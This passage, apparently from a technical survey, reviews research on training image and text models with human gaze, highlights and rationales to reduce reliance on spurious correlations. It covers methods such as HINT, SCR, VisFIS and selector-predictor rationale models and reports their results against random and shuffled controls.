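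Gaze can also be split between two places. In a Ms. Pac-Man example from Saran and colleagues, the gaze map had two separate peaks and the reward network learned to use only one. The gaze was informative in this case, but the loss did not transfer all of that information to the network.

When a robot has several cameras, transferring the person's gaze point from one view to the others adds its own error. In GazeAct, the operator watches one camera view at a time, while the policy receives images from all of them. Pani and colleagues estimate the depth of the point the person is looking at, calculate where it should appear in the other views and refine the position by matching visual details. On 300 frames that a person had checked by hand, the transferred point was off by 1.36 patches on average.

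The transfer fails when something blocks the second camera's view or the two views barely overlap. Over five representative tasks, it succeeded for 71.0% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79.4% in the left. For the rest, the method uses the centre of the image as the target, so between a fifth and nearly a third of the wrist-camera targets are not based on gaze. In the ablation, training on central targets alone gave a lower success rate than training on no targets. The harm may be smaller here, since a wrist camera often points at whatever the gripper is approaching. Leaving out the gaze loss for those images would avoid training on positions nobody had looked at, but Pani and colleagues do not report testing this.

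## Highlighted image regions and the test with random highlights

Most gaze studies compared training with human gaze to training without it. A network trained with gaze learns where people looked, but it also has to satisfy an added loss, which can change its behaviour regardless of where the highlights are. Replacing the human highlights with random ones separates the two effects. In 2020, researchers ran this test on two methods for answering questions about pictures. Both methods had raised accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, and they did just as well with random highlights.

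### Questions that give away their answers

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question and picks an answer from a long list. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. Wu and Mooney (2019) note in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that about 40% of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do well on them without using the picture. Because the spurious correlate is the wording of the question, a highlight on the picture cannot exclude it the way a gaze mask excludes a number in the corner of a screen. The highlight can only make the model depend more on the picture.

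The dataset VQA-CPv2 tests for this habit. It rearranges an ordinary dataset, VQAv2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the most frequent sport might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is more frequent in training and "yes" in the test.

Only a small part of the data has human highlights. In the VQA-HAT collection, people sharpened the parts of a blurred picture that they needed to answer the question. In VQA-X, people wrote a sentence justifying the answer, and a program can match the nouns in that sentence to objects in the picture. Most of the experiments below use UpDn, a model that detects objects, describes each one with a list of numbers, and combines these descriptions using attention weights.

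### Two ways to train on human highlights

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, turn the human map into one score per detected object. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average human importance inside object $k$'s box and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it, the score is

$$s_k=\frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

An object with averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The network's own importance $\alpha_k$ is the sum of the gradients of the right answer's score with respect to the numbers describing the object. The two quantities have different scales, so the method, HINT, compares only their order:

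$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert+\lambda L_{\text{label}}$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains every pair of objects that the network and the person rank in opposite orders. Suppose a person considers the bananas more important than the market stall behind them, but the network gives the stall 0.5 and the bananas 0.2. That pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

With highlights for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% when answer frequencies changed. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights. This made the network's attention more like a person's but left accuracy at 39.4%, because the later layers could still produce an answer from the question without using the picture. They hid objects one at a time to measure how much each affected the answer. Attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with this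 measure, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

Wu and Mooney noticed that a network can depend on the right object and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, their baseline answered "hot dog", a frequent answer in training, while relying on the banana in his hand. Their method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), therefore uses two losses. Let $S(a,v_i)$ be the summed gradient of answer $a$'s probability with respect to object $i$, $a^*$ the right answer, and $\mathcal I$ a small set of objects that the highlight suggests. The first loss is

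$$L_{\text{infl}}=\min_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{j\notin\mathcal I}\max\big(S(a^*,v_j)-S(a^*,v_i),\,0\big)$$

It reaches zero when at least one suggested object influences the right answer as much as every object outside the set. Since only one object has to meet this condition, the set can include some irrelevant ones. The second loss takes the most influential suggested object $v^*$ and up to five wrong answers $\mathcal B$ that the network prefers to the right one:

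$$L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a\in\mathcal B}w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is larger for answers whose meaning is further from the right one. Bedrooms are the most common room in training, so networks often mistake bathrooms for bedrooms. This loss makes the sink count towards "bathroom" and not towards "bedroom".

SCR reached 49.5% with written justifications and 49.1% with the sharpening maps. It reached 48.5% without any human highlights, when a program took the objects from the words of the question and answer instead.

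### Replacing the highlights with random ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, trained both methods on highlights that ought to be useless. They inverted the human scores, so the least relevant objects got the highest scores. They also drew random scores between 0 and 1, either once for all of training or again on each pass through the data. Each figure is an average over five runs.

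| Highlights | VQA-CPv2 test, HINT | VQA-CPv2 test, SCR | VQA-CPv2 training, HINT | VQA-CPv2 training, SCR | Ordinary VQAv2, HINT | Ordinary VQAv2, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
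| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

HINT scored 8.0 points higher with random highlights than with none, and another 0.1 points higher with human highlights. None of the differences between kinds of highlight was statistically significant.

The gain came mostly from yes-or-no questions. The baseline had learned to answer "no" and got 41.1% of them right. HINT got 65.2% right with human highlights and about 67% with random ones. Since "yes" is more common in the test, anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" raises the score. Accuracy stayed between 11% and 14% on questions about numbers, which depend much more on the picture because the model has to find and count objects.

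Shrestha and colleagues call this a regularization effect, meaning that the added loss keeps the network from fitting the training data so closely. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points, and accuracy also fell on ordinary VQAv2, where the habits learned in training still help. A network that had learned to use the picture should have done well on both datasets.

To test this explanation, they replaced the highlights with a penalty that uses no information about the picture:

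$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,\mathbf 0)$$

Here $P$ contains the predicted score of every possible answer, $A$ the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the right answer's. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test, higher than HINT with human highlights. With $\lambda=1$, a network free to set each score separately would minimize this loss by halving all of them, which leaves the top answer unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from how the additional training changes a real network, and the experiments don't show what those changes are.

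Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether correct answers depended on the right part of the image. They counted an answer as properly grounded if the object that most influenced it was among the three most relevant according to the human highlights. Only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded. Both figures were higher than for models trained on useless highlights, so the human highlights had some effect on what the models relied on.

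The equal totals also hide a difference between types of question. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human highlights and 45.1% with random ones. HINT's difference on these questions was only 0.6 points. On yes-or-no questions, SCR scored higher with random highlights (74.7% against 70.3%), which offset the difference in the total. The content of the highlights may therefore have helped SCR with questions that have many possible answers, while the reversed frequencies of "yes" and "no" cancelled the benefit in the total. Later studies report scores on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number separately, as Teney and colleagues recommended.

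### Four objectives with their own controls

Human highlights can also beat random ones merely because the random ones hurt performance, as uniform and central gaze targets did in GazeAct. A fair test also needs a good baseline without highlights. Shuffled highlights, which researchers have used in language inference, are a stricter control than random ones.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, set out to find a method that would pass such a test. Let $e$ mark the relevant objects and $u$ the rest, and let $x_e$ and $x_u$ be inputs in which a constant replaces every object outside the named set. The method, VisFIS, adds four terms to the usual loss:

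$$L_{\text{suff}}=\mathrm{CE}(f(x_e),y),\qquad L_{\text{unc}}=\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,f(x_u))$$

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\lVert M_u\rVert_1,\qquad L_{\text{align}}=-\cos(e,M)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing an answer, and $M$ is the network's gradient-based map of object importance. The sufficiency term is a form of masked training, the invariance term is an outside penalty on the importance $M_u$ of unmarked objects, and the alignment term is a form of matching.

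The uncertainty term trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all answers when only irrelevant objects are visible. The network still receives the question, so it is penalized if it answers "tennis" from the words alone. This term is therefore the most direct way to counter the language habit.

Ying and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with exact masks. GQA contains photographs with questions and a list of the objects relevant to each question. VQA-HAT contains the maps people made by sharpening pictures. The table gives accuracy when answer frequencies changed. The VQA-HAT figures exclude yes-or-no and number questions.

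| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Objects hidden at random, no highlights | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS with real highlights | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random highlights | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS passes the test that HINT and SCR failed. It also improved accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points over training on labels only when answer frequencies stayed the same, so its gains did not come from sacrificing performance on familiar data. Random highlights lowered accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, so the 10.5-point gap between real and random highlights overstates how much the highlights' content helps. The 4.7-point lead over hiding objects at random is a better estimate. With LXMERT, a stronger model already trained on a large collection of pictures and text,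 VisFIS raised CLEVR-XAI accuracy by only about one point.

They then randomized the highlights for one term at a time while the other three kept the real ones. On CLEVR-XAI, where training on labels alone gave 36.8% and the full method 43.8%, the results were:

| Term | Accuracy with this term alone | Accuracy of full method with this term's highlights randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 36.7% |
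| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 39.6% |

The invariance term worked just as well with random highlights, so its contribution looks like regularization. The sufficiency term depended most on what was highlighted. Its random version hid the same randomly chosen objects every time a question appeared in training. When these included the relevant objects, the network still had to give the right answer, which may have taught it to answer from the question alone, without using the image. Hiding a new random selection each time did no such harm, and by itself achieved more than half of the gain from the sufficiency term with real highlights.

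The best model did not have the most human-like importance map. The rank correlation between the network's map and the highlights was 0.29 with labels only, 0.37 with the alignment term alone and 0.23 with full VisFIS. Ying and colleagues found that agreement with the highlights predicted correct answers only when the map was faithful, meaning that it correctly identified what the network relied on. Across about four million predictions, answers with highly faithful maps were right about 90% of the time when the map agreed closely with the highlights, and about 12.5% of the time when agreement was lowest. For unfaithful maps, accuracy hardly varied with agreement. These are correlations, so they do not establish that making a faithful map more human-like improves the answers.

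They also measured how well models answered using only the relevant objects, ignored irrelevant ones and stayed uncertain when there was no evidence. Adding these measures to ordinary test accuracy did not improve predictions of how a model would do when answer frequencies changed. Scores for being "right for the right reasons" are therefore a poor substitute for a test in which the correlate no longer predicts the answer.

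### Marks on objects the network cannot identify

Another possible explanation for the random-highlight result is that the human highlights were nearly useless by the time they reached the network. A person marks a region of a picture, but UpDn receives only a detector's descriptions of objects. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a highlight on that object trains the network to answer "cow" from a description of a horse.

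In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30% of the training questions in their version of GQA came with descriptions of everything relevant. The usual way of transferring a highlight selects any object whose box overlaps enough with the marked one. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them had the right content.

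They replaced the detector's descriptions with readable ones, made from each object's name, attributes and position, so they could check the content. For training, they corrected wrong descriptions of relevant objects and added missing ones. They did not repair the test descriptions, but they separately scored the questions whose descriptions were already complete. The table shows how much adding highlights to the same descriptions changed accuracy when answer frequencies changed.

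| Method | Original descriptions, all questions | Repaired training, marks matched by position, complete questions | Repaired training, marks matched by position and content, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

Better-matched marks helped all four methods, even though the last two columns used the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the content of the highlights can matter, though it is not a control with random highlights. Even attention alignment, which had failed in Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment, became useful, so its failure there may have been partly due to bad marks as well as to later layers not using the attended objects.

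The repair itself brought the largest improvement, raising accuracy without any highlights from 55.9% to 62.5% on the complete questions. Because Reich and Schultz repaired only the objects relevant to each question, the repair also supplied some of the information that a highlight would.

The argument does not yet extend to ordinary human highlights, since the same corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. Its questions often require common sense, and the annotations available for correcting the descriptions covered only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA. The corrections also require detailed annotations of each picture, which are rarely available outside research.

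### Chest drains and skin lesions

Some shortcuts in medical scans come from treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain to release it. A network can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the condition, which makes it least useful for patients who haven't been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, and chance is 0.5.

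The drain remains a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data in which 75% of the scans with pneumothorax contain a drain, and tests on equal numbers of scans with each of the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, present or absent.

*Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more precise location labels reduce such reliance. Some networks were trained with a yes-or-no label for each image, others with boxes around the abnormality, and others with exact outlines. The boxes and outlines are the training labels, so the network learns to predict where the abnormality is and needs no added loss on its saliency map. Robust AUROC measures performance only on scans that break the training pattern, such as those with a drain but no pneumothorax.

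| Labels | Chest X-rays, all scans | Chest X-rays, robust | Skin lesions, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

Location labels helped greatly on chest X-rays. Scores across all scans barely differed, so an ordinary test would not have shown most of the improvement. GEORGE, a method for finding hidden subgroups from yes-or-no labels, reached a robust AUROC of only 0.634.

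When someone outlines a pneumothorax on a scan, every pixel outside the outline is labelled "not abnormal", including most of any drain. A yes-or-no label for the whole scan lacks this information. A single outlined scan with both a drain and a pneumothorax therefore contains many counterexamples to the rule that drains indicate the condition, much as the clip of the empty gripper did in the robot example. Saab and colleagues prove a similar result, assuming that spurious features and abnormalities never overlap. As the labelled region shrinks to the exact abnormality, knowing whether a pixel in it belongs to a spurious feature gives less and less information about whether that pixel is abnormal.

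In practice, the tip of a drain may lie inside the pneumothorax, and the rest of the tube points towards it. Saab and colleagues suggest this is one reason the robust score stayed below the overall score even with exact outlines. Another possible reason is that treated cases may be more severe and easier to outline.

The skin-lesion task, telling melanomas from harmless lesions, tests the effect of overlap more directly. Its training images contained seven spurious features whose correlations with the diagnosis reversed in the test. Hair always overlapped the lesion, gel bubbles did in about half of the images that had them, and ruler marks did in about a fifth. The network trained on outlines depended most on these three features and least on dark image corners, which rarely touched a lesion. Training on boxes worked no better than training on yes-or-no labels. The boxes covered about 50%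 more of the image than the outlines, so they included more of every spurious feature.

Saab and colleagues' main experiments did not include outlines in random places, but the failure of boxes on skin lesions suggests that having a network predict a location is not enough and that the location must exclude the correlated feature. Saab and colleagues estimate that, for 10,000 abnormal scans, boxes add about $280 to the cost of yes-or-no labels, while more precise outlines add about $12,200, assuming 45 clicks per outline. However, outlining only 300 abnormal X-rays still raised robust AUROC by about 0.2.

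*Look at What Matters* (2026) trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and added a marker that correlated with the grade. The marker lay either in a corner outside the visible retina or at a fixed place inside it, within the relevant region. When the researchers reversed the correlation for markers inside the retina, every method they tested remained vulnerable. The study shows how hard it is to remove a correlate inside the relevant region, but it does not test human highlights, because its own method learns where to look from severity grades.

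When two diseases appear on the same scan, a network can also learn to recognize one from signs of the other. Faruqui and Dubey compare the saliency map for each finding only with the boxes for that finding. This penalizes the network for relying on signs of another finding, unless those signs fall inside a box for the finding being recognized.

A region label can also exclude too much. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (Parmar et al., 2022) found that parts of a scan outside the outlined abnormality contain useful evidence. Methods that restricted a network to the abnormality, including the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, did no better than ordinary training. Wider masks that covered all the relevant regions significantly improved results on scans from new sources, but these methods beat ordinary training only when they also had more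 training data.

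## Highlighted text as supervision

The doubt about random highlights applies to text as well. Annotators can mark the words or sentences that justify a label, which researchers call a rationale. With text, researchers can also directly test whether a model has learned to find evidence or only sentences that look like evidence, by adding a misleading sentence to a passage without changing the right answer.

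### Deleting the marked phrases

Training on rationales goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of them went through 1,800 film reviews and marked the phrases that would tell a reader to see or avoid the film, eight or nine per review on average. For each marked phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. Let $x$ represent the words in the review, $v$ the words in the copy, $w$ the weights of a linear classifier, and $y$ the label, +1 or −1. Apart from some tolerance for exceptions, training requires

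$$y\,w\cdot x\ge 1,\qquad y\,w\cdot(x-v)\ge\mu$$

The first condition requires the right label. The second requires the classifier to be more confident about the complete review than about the copy, by at least $\mu$. With 1,600 training reviews, training with both conditions raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 91.7% when only half of the reviews were marked. For three of the four people whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, judging a review and marking phrases took roughly twice as long as only judging it.

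The second condition involves only the words that disappear from the review when the phrase is cut. It never penalizes the classifier for using unmarked text, so a phrase that the annotator missed does no harm. This suited the annotators' instructions, which were not to go out of their way to mark everything. The unmarked text was also useful, since a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases cut out.

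The condition applies to a phrase's total weight. If an annotator marks "the romance was enchanting", the model can satisfy the condition by giving more weight to either "romance" or "enchanting". It can learn which word signals praise only from other reviews, such as one that complains about a dull romance.

### Selecting text before predicting

Much of the later work uses two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole input $x$ and gives each word or sentence $t$ a value $z_t$, 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it. The predictor receives only the selected text, $z\odot x$, and chooses the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this design in 2016. It needs no human highlights, because the two networks can learn together from the labels, with an extra loss term that keeps the selection short. The design is attractive because a person can see exactly which text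 the predictor received.

That guarantee covers less than it seems to, because the selector processes the whole text and its choice can reveal the label. Suppose every review contains both a full stop and a comma. If the selector picks the full stop in positive reviews and the comma in negative ones, the predictor can get every label right from punctuation alone. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) report a real case in which a model judged a beer's appearance from a single full stop. The punctuation had no connection with the label in the original data, so the selector had created the spurious correlation. To prevent this, they train a third network to find selections that push the predictor towards a wrong label, then train the predictor to assign equal probability to each label when given those selections.

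Human rationales can also discourage such hints, since they give the selector a target from outside the pair. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, add them as the last term of the loss:

$$L=-\log p(y\mid z\odot x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\gamma\sum_t z^*_t\log p(z_t\mid x)$$

The first term, averaged over random selections, rewards predicting the right label. The second keeps the share of selected text close to a preset level. In the third, $z^*_t$ is 1 for a marked sentence and 0 otherwise, so training raises the probability of selecting each marked sentence. As written, the third term is zero for unmarked sentences, and only the second term discourages selecting them.

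### A misleading sentence at test time

A selector should protect the predictor from irrelevant text by leaving it out. Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks with sentence-level rationales. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right, and in SQuAD, it finds the answer in the passage. At test time, they added a sentence that shares words with the claim or question but is irrelevant to it. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the article about Lopez.

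The table shows scores before and after adding the sentence, averaged over placing it first and last. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, and the others are accuracies.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole passage | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Selects first, no human rationales | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
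| Selects first, human rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

The selecting model lost 5.2 points on FEVER, 1.8 on MultiRC and 20.6 on SQuAD without human rationales, and 8.8, 5.0 and 30.0 with them. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervising the selector with human rationales does not guarantee robustness.

After the misleading sentence was added, the models scored nearly the same with and without rationales, so these results don't establish that the rationales made the models fragile. On MultiRC and SQuAD, the supervised model lost more only because it started higher. On FEVER, the higher start accounts for 2.4 of the 3.6 points of extra loss. The rationales improved ordinary performance, and the misleading sentence cancelled the improvement. The SQuAD result also provides little evidence about human judgement, because that dataset has no human marks and Chen and colleagues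 used the sentence containing the answer instead.

Adding random words or an arbitrary sentence from Wikipedia lowered the models' scores by only about one or two points. The damage therefore depends on how closely the added sentence resembles relevant text.

### What the selector had learned

Chen and colleagues looked at which sentences the selectors chose on FEVER when the misleading one came first:

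| Selected sentences | Without human rationales | With human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right and misleading | 34% | 77% |
| Right only | 32% | 11% |
| Misleading only | 22% | 12% |
| Neither | 12% | 0% |

With human rationales, the selector chose the right sentence in 88% of cases, up from 66%, but it also chose the misleading sentence in 88% of cases, up from 56%. This may be because the selector had learned what marked sentences look like. A sentence that shows whether a claim is true usually repeats some of the claim's words, and perhaps few other sentences in the training passages do.

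Hotel reviews support this explanation most clearly. A selector had learned, without human marks, to find the words that reveal a guest's opinion of the hotel's cleanliness. When Chen and colleagues added a remark that "my car" was clean or dirty, the selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the adjective was "old" or "new". It had learned which words matter, but not that they must describe the hotel. On hotel reviews with such remarks, the selecting model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3%, a larger drop than for a model that used the full text. This kind of mistake can therefore occur without human marks.

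The selectors had probably learned something about position as well as word overlap. On SQuAD, the selecting model without human rationales fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the misleading sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

The figure of 77% is also hard to interpret because both selectors had to choose a fixed share of the passage, about 40% on FEVER. If a person would have marked only one sentence in a passage of ten, the selector still had to choose three more, and it would choose whatever looked most like evidence. It may have ranked the right sentence first and the misleading one second, which would be a much smaller error than confusing the two. Limiting it to one sentence would show which it ranked higher. A test of word overlap alone would need added sentences that are equally irrelevant but share different numbers of words with the claim. Chen and colleagues did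 not run either test, and they did not train a selector on shuffled rationales.

Their remedy inserts two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalizes the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this cut the supervised model's accuracy loss from 8.8 to 3.9 points. The selector now chose the misleading sentence in about 30% of cases and still found the right one in 89%. On MultiRC, the loss barely changed, from 5.0 to 4.6 points. On FEVER, the remedy also raised the accuracy of the model without human rationales from 82.6% to 87.0% when the misleading sentence was present, slightly above the supervised model's 86.1%.

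The remedy's success on FEVER suggests that word overlap is not the whole explanation. A random Wikipedia sentence shares few words with the claim, so learning to reject it doesn't teach the selector to rely less on overlap. The selector must have picked up some other cue, perhaps a name or topic that appears nowhere else in the passage, such as Jason Bourne in an article about Jennifer Lopez. If so, the remedy may teach the selector to detect inserted sentences more than to judge relevance, and it might not help with a misleading sentence that belongs in the article, such as one about the marriage of Lopez's sister.

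### Marked words in language inference

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) got a more favourable result by supervising attention. They trained models to decide whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often learn to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because certain words in it tend to appear with certain labels.

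In one example from the SNLI dataset, the premise describes a dog swimming and the hypothesis has it sleeping in its bed. The annotator's explanation for the contradiction mentions "dog", "sleeping" and "swims", so these become the highlighted words. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) report in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that "sleeping" is one of the words most strongly correlated with contradiction in SNLI. The highlight therefore covers both the shortcut and the real reason. It can still help by marking "swims", which appears only in the premise.

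Stacey and colleagues gave each marked word an equal share $d_i$ of a total of 1 and trained the attention weights $a_{h,i}$ in the model's last layer to match:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i(a_{h,i}-d_i)^2$$

Here $h$ runs over the $H$ attention heads that receive supervision. Training three of the twelve heads worked better than training all of them, probably because the heads have different functions. As a control, they shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence. The results for BERT, a small language model, were:

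| Test | No highlights | Shuffled highlights | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 89.50% | 90.17% |
| SNLI examples that the hypothesis alone does not give away | 79.36% | 78.84% | 80.15% |
| MultiNLI, a different dataset | 72.40% | 71.37% | 73.28% |
| HANS, built to defeat simple rules about shared words and grammar | 56.83% | – | 58.42% |
| ANLI, written to be hard for models | 31.81% | – | 31.41% |

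The highlights improved accuracy on SNLI and most of the other tests. The gains, averaged over 25 training runs, were small but statistically significant. Accuracy fell on ANLI, but not significantly. For DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on SNLI was only 0.1 points.

The shuffled targets did worse than no highlights, so regularization alone cannot explain the gains. It did explain them for the visual-question methods that worked equally well with random highlights. Supervising all twelve heads raised the share of attention on the premise from 23% to 51%, which Stacey and colleagues suggest is why the model improved where the hypothesis alone misleads. But shuffling kept each sentence's total share the same, so the shuffled targets also trained the model to attend more to the premise. Since they lowered accuracy, it must matter which words in the premise the model attends to.

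### Which marked words are useful

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) asked why human rationales so rarely improve a model's accuracy. When they gave a trained model only the marked text from MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the marks did contain useful information. They then introduced random errors into the marks to see which errors mattered.

Dropping marked words hurt much more than adding the same number of unmarked ones. The marked words lost their advantage over the full text once about 40% of them were gone. In one passage, a girl calls all five of her friends, and the question is how many people she called. If the word "five" is dropped, no other marked word can replace it, while a few extra words about her birthday party do little harm. The usual loss for training a selector treats the two kinds of error as equally serious.

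Whole rationales also differ in usefulness. For 26% of them, the model gave the wrong answer from the marked text alone. In about a quarter of those cases, it would have been right with the full passage, so the rationale had left out something the model needed. In a similar case from FEVER, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., and the human rationale leaves out the sentence naming the company's actual owner.

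Carton and colleagues tried four changes to the standard selector:

- penalizing missed words more than extra ones
- selecting whole sentences
- tagging words as important or unimportant without hiding any from the predictor
- ignoring rationales from which the model could not get the right answer

On MultiRC, the best combination used the first three and reached 71.2%, compared with 68.1% for a model without rationales and 67.0% for the standard supervised selector. The gain over the model without rationales was 1.3 points on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. The e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. These results are for the best of 72 variants on MultiRC and FEVER and 36 on e-SNLI, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

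Ignoring unhelpful rationales had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. Carton and colleagues suggest that it left the selector with too little training data. It also made the selector worse at finding the useful rationales.

Their finding that extra words do little harm holds for words chosen at random. The sentence about Jason Bourne is also extra text, and it did great damage. A selector that favours completeness will therefore tend to do well on ordinary passages but let in more text that only looks relevant. Tagging words without hiding any leaves the misleading sentence in the predictor's input.

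In e-SNLI, the pattern of marks can reveal the label, because annotators received different instructions for different labels. A model given only the marked text reached almost 100% accuracy after some training. A selector that imitates such marks could learn to encode the label in the pattern of its choices, as in the punctuation example.

### Explanations written in sentences

An annotator can also write an explanation, which can state how two words are related, while a highlight only marks them. Ross and colleagues trained models to give a label and then write such an explanation. Because the label comes first, the explanation cannot help the model work out an answer at test time, so any benefit must come from what the model learns in training.

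They trained more than 700 models of up to 774 million parameters on language inference and common-sense questions. The explanations tended to help against spurious correlates when there were few training examples, but often hurt when there were many. Within a model family, larger models generally benefited more. With 1,000 inference examples, explanations raised the accuracy of BART-large, one of the bigger models, by 2.0 points on test questions where the shortcuts fail. Shuffled explanations, each attached to the wrong example, lowered it by 2.5 points. So the content of the explanations mattered here as well, although both estimates are uncertain.

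On common-sense questions, training BART-large on explanations of why the right answer is right raised its accuracy by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and shortened versions still lowered it. Ross and colleagues suggest that most of the words in the harmful explanations concern topics related to the wrong answers.

### Why the results differ

Stacey et al. and Chen et al. changed different things at test time. In Stacey et al.'s examples where the hypothesis alone is misleading, a model has to use the premise, and the human marks direct it there. Chen et al.'s misleading sentence resembles the claim, as marked text does. The closest equivalent among Stacey et al.'s tests is HANS, in which many hypotheses repeat the premise's words without following from it. The supervised model scored 58.4% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. High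 word overlap is also the strongest shortcut that Ross et al. found in SNLI. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since neither found that human marks help much against a spurious feature that the marked text also has.

Mistakes also do more harm in a select-then-predict model, because the predictor never receives the text that the selector drops. Complete marks therefore matter more for a selector than for Stacey's model, which still reads every word, so an incomplete mark can only have a small effect on it. Carton and colleagues gained most on MultiRC, whose rationales contain the two to four sentences needed for the answer. Zaidan's deletion method can work with incomplete marks because it learns only from what the annotator did mark.

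The choice of test can hide a benefit as well as a weakness. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of matching a model's importance scores to human rationales on two tasks and six datasets. Matching had little effect on new examples from the training source, but it sometimes brought large gains on other datasets and on examples edited to change the right answer. The amount of training data also matters, though not in the same way for every method. Stacey's attention loss still helped with about 550,000 training examples, while the written explanations in Ross's experiments often hurt performance with far fewer.

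### Rationales and large language models

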